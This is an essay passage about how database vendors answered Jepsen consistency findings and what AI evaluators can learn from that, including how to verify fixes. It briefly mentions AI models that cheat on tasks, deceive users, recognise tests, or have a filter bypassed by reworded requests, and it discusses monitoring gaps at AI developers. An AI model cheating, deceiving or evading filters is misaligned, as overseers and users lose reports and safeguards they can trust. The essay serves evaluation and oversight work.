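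Redpanda has a point, because a product can't violate a guarantee that nobody made. But it also admitted that Kafka's transactions had no formal model, and that their rules were scattered through documents and code. Kingsbury had compared them to "a choose-your-own-adventure book in which half the pages are missing". A customer who read the word "transaction" could reasonably expect more than the protocol provided. The most useful part of the reply is its list of rules that the next tester can check, for example that transactions may interleave and that order holds only within one partition of the data.

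The two accounts also differ on what was still unresolved. Jepsen listed lost or stale messages as under investigation, but Redpanda wrote that it had no known consistency problems. Redpanda may have regarded this behavior as part of the protocol. Someone who read only Redpanda's reply would not have known that the question was open.

Calling the behavior "by design" also didn't settle whether the protocol was safe. In 2024, while testing Bufstream, another Kafka-compatible system, Jepsen found that Kafka's transaction protocol could lose writes and apply only part of a transaction. Buf fixed the bugs in its own product within a few versions. The protocol's problems remained, and one vendor can't easily fix a protocol that several products share.

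### MongoDB: quoting only the good results

Jepsen published five reports on MongoDB between 2013 and 2020. The 2017 report described flaws that could lose writes a majority of nodes had confirmed. MongoDB worked with Jepsen to add the tests to its routine checks of new code, and introduced linearizable reads.

In its 2018 report, Jepsen found that MongoDB did not lose inserted documents during partitions, and that operations on single documents appeared linearizable. But causal sessions, a feature that should let a client see its own operations in a sensible order, worked as promised only if the client requested majority confirmation of both reads and writes, which the default settings did not do. Jepsen noted that MongoDB had updated its documentation to reflect this.

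MongoDB was less careful on its web page about Jepsen. It cited the favourable results but left out the failures at weaker settings, and ranked its guarantees among the strongest of any database. In the May 2020 report on version 4.2.6, Kingsbury objected to the omission and asked MongoDB to present the findings in context. He had also retested MongoDB's transactions and found that they violated snapshot isolation, although MongoDB advertised "full ACID" guarantees. The default settings could still lose writes.

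A tester can make selective quotation harder by putting the conditions in the same sentence as the result. "Linearizable with majority reads and writes, but not by default" is harder to misuse than a paragraph of praise followed by a table of settings. AI evaluators should likewise name the harness in the same sentence as the score, since a company could easily quote the higher of GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores without the lower.

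### Galera: tickets that stay open

Kingsbury first tested Galera in 2015. *Jepsen MariaDB Galera Cluster* showed transactions reading partly committed changes, even though Galera was advertised as providing snapshot isolation. Galera's maker, Codership, had deliberately omitted a rule called first-committer-wins, under which the second of two conflicting transactions must abort. MariaDB bought Codership in 2025, and Kingsbury still found lost updates in Galera in 2026.

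He had asked for help on MariaDB's mailing list before publishing, and acknowledged that he might have set up the cluster incorrectly. Teemu Ollakka replied that the likely cause of the lost data was the setting that let nodes confirm transactions before writing them to disk. Ollakka ran the test a few times with the safer setting and saw no failures.

The diagnosis explained most of the losses but not all. Kingsbury's original command ran five tests of five minutes each and only crashed nodes. He later found the rarer loss by combining crashes with partitions, and it took hours to appear. His ticket for it gives a command for 500 five-minute runs, or about 42 hours of testing. To reproduce a finding, a company therefore needs to know which faults the tester injected and how long the tests ran, in addition to having the test program.

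On 23 November 2026, eight months after publication, two of the problems were still unresolved and had critical priority. Kingsbury's *Galera* ticket about the rarer loss was marked "Stalled", with six days of work logged, and the one about stale reads was marked "Needs Feedback", with nearly twelve. MariaDB had clearly worked on both, but customers still had no fix. In April, MariaDB's *Galera* ticket about the lost updates already had a developer, shortened test scripts and a target in the third quarter.

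Kingsbury's *Galera* ticket about the recommended setting suggests a much easier fix, which is to warn in the documentation that the setting can lose committed transactions. A vendor can do that long before it changes a replication design, and customers can protect themselves in the meantime. For example, Jepsen reported that NATS had documented its default two-minute flush and was considering the other issues.

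Rivals may add some pressure. Continuent, which sells competing database clustering software, used the 2026 report to compare its product with Galera. Continuent has an obvious interest in the comparison, but customers can use the report to ask both vendors about specific failures.

### Vendors that run the tests themselves

Because Jepsen's software is free, a vendor can use it without hiring Jepsen. In 2026, for example, ArcadeDB announced "34 Jepsen Tests, 34 Passes." It stated prominently that this was not an official Jepsen analysis and that Jepsen had not run, reviewed or certified the tests. It also published the code and invited Kingsbury to find fault with it.

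The tests used five nodes, six workloads and up to seven fault settings, including crashes, pauses and partitions. Most runs lasted 90 seconds, so all 34 together took at most 51 minutes. A bug that appeared at random once every three hours would have about a 75% chance of not appearing in any of them. ArcadeDB lists long runs, disk damage and slow links between regions among the things it did not test.

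It also turned off the check for one anomaly, in which transactions read each other's changes in a circle. ArcadeDB explained that its test program read data in a separate call after each commit, which produced false alarms. That may be true, but with the check off, the test would also pass a database that had the anomaly, so changing the test program would have been better.

The 34 passes are some evidence that ArcadeDB handles common faults. They would be more convincing if ArcadeDB had also shown its tests catching a bug. Vitastor's account of testing its own software, Antietcd, includes an aborted read and other anomalies, so readers know that those tests could detect at least some real errors.

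Other vendors have used Jepsen's name with less explanation. AllocDB, a small database built by people working with AI, is labelled "Jepsen-Verified", but Jepsen's list of analyses up to December 2025 does not include it. ParticleDB's documentation described two of its modes as "Jepsen-safe". Kingsbury could not tell what this meant, because Jepsen judges a database against the claims in its documentation, and these claims referred back to Jepsen.

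AI evaluators could face the same problem as more developers cite outside tests in their advertising. A contract can require the developer to name the model version and link to the full findings whenever it uses the evaluator's name. For tests that a developer runs itself, ArcadeDB's disclaimer and list of omissions are worth copying.

### Testing the repaired version

A vendor's claim to have fixed a bug also needs testing. Kingsbury tested TigerBeetle up to version 0.16.30, but two of the ten fixes arrived in 0.16.43, so readers of the report have only TigerBeetle's word that those two work. A table of findings should separate fixes that the tester has checked from those that only the company has reported.

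The tester should first rerun the original test on the old version, to confirm that it still fails, and then run it on the new one. Repeating the whole set of tests is also worthwhile, because a release that fixes one bug can introduce another. TigerBeetle 0.16.26 fixed the crashes from flipped bits, but it also changed how nodes share their saved state, which could crash a node that was catching up during an upgrade. The vendor had already released several later versions when Kingsbury found the problem, so it published instructions for upgrading safely instead of a patch.

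Testing again after a year or two can also reveal new problems. Jepsen tested the graph database Dgraph in 2018 and again in 2020. Jepsen reported that Dgraph's developers had resolved every issue from the first analysis, but it found five new safety issues in the second, all connected with moving data between groups of nodes. A check limited to the old bugs would have missed them.

MariaDB's new setting has had only a partial check, much less than a full report, but the result is encouraging. While investigating Galera in 2026, Kingsbury mentioned that successive reads of a list on a single MariaDB node were consistent with one another.

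### How AI developers have responded

Outside findings about AI have sometimes led to changes, although it is often hard to tell how much they contributed. After METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in October 2026, OpenAI extended the monitoring to cover more. Apollo Research advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic released a later version. Developers normally keep training a model until shortly before release, so Anthropic might have replaced the early version anyway.

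In the dispute over Llama 4 Maverick, LMArena changed its ranking and its policy, but the model stayed the same. This corrected a misleading impression, much as a database vendor might correct its documentation without changing the software.

Some criticism has not produced the change the critics wanted. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 still relies mainly on judgement, despite the Future of Life Institute's earlier objection. Like Redpanda, Anthropic defended its design, and it gave reasons. Critics can disagree with those reasons, but they can't fairly say Anthropic failed to respond.

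It's too early to judge the response to METR's October review of Anthropic's Risk Report. METR agreed with the rating, so Anthropic could accept every criticism without changing the rating. The next Risk Report will be a better test. METR could then list the gaps it found and mark each as closed, disputed or still open.

Most AI evaluations would be helped by a table like the one in the TigerBeetle report, which lists each problem, what triggers it and the version that fixed it. AI evaluators seldom publish one. Without it, a developer can answer a long review by discussing only its easiest points, and readers may not notice what the response leaves out.

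### Why repair is harder for a model

TigerBeetle fixed its incorrect timestamps within a week because the cause was a single object that several responses shared. An AI developer can't usually find one place in a model's weights that makes the model deceive users or cheat on tasks. The developer can instead train the model further, add a filter, or restrict what the model may do. A filter can be quick to install, but it leaves the tendency in the model, and a differently worded request may get past it.

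Further training often reduces a bad behaviour without removing it, which makes the repair expensive to verify. Suppose a model cheats in 4% of cases and the developer says that training has halved the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the evaluator needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent cases for each version of the model. For a fall from 4% to 2%, that is about 1,140 cases per version. If the evaluator has only 100, a real improvement will usually look like chance.

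The retest also needs new cases. If the evaluator gave the developer its failing examples, the retrained model may do well on those and badly on similar ones. It may also have become better at recognising the test. An evaluator can give the developer half of the failing cases, keep the other half private, and write new cases for the retest. If the model improves much more on the half the developer saw, the repair probably hasn't generalised.

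### What makes a company act

A database customer who learns that a product loses acknowledged writes has a direct reason to complain or leave, because the lost data is their own. Leaving can be slow and costly, since they have to move the data and often rewrite programs. Switching between AI models is sometimes easier, particularly for a business whose software can already call several of them.

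Customers switch providers over problems that affect them, however. A business will care if a coding agent deletes its files or cheats on its tasks, so public comparisons such as Gray Swan's could put pressure on developers. The same business has much less reason to leave because a model might help a stranger make a weapon, or because the developer's monitoring is weak, since most of that harm would fall on other people. Pressure to fix these problems has to come from elsewhere, such as employees, the press or the law.

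In the United States, companies still face little legal pressure. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may start work before the standards are ready.

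The European Commission has stronger powers. According to an August 2026 report in The Next Web, the EU's AI Act has allowed it since August 2 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum fine would be 600 million euros, far more than the cost of a thorough retest.

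Jepsen could only ask a company for an answer, but an auditor or regulator can require one. A company can answer every question without fixing the problem, so an audit should also set a deadline for the repair and arrange for someone outside the company to test it.
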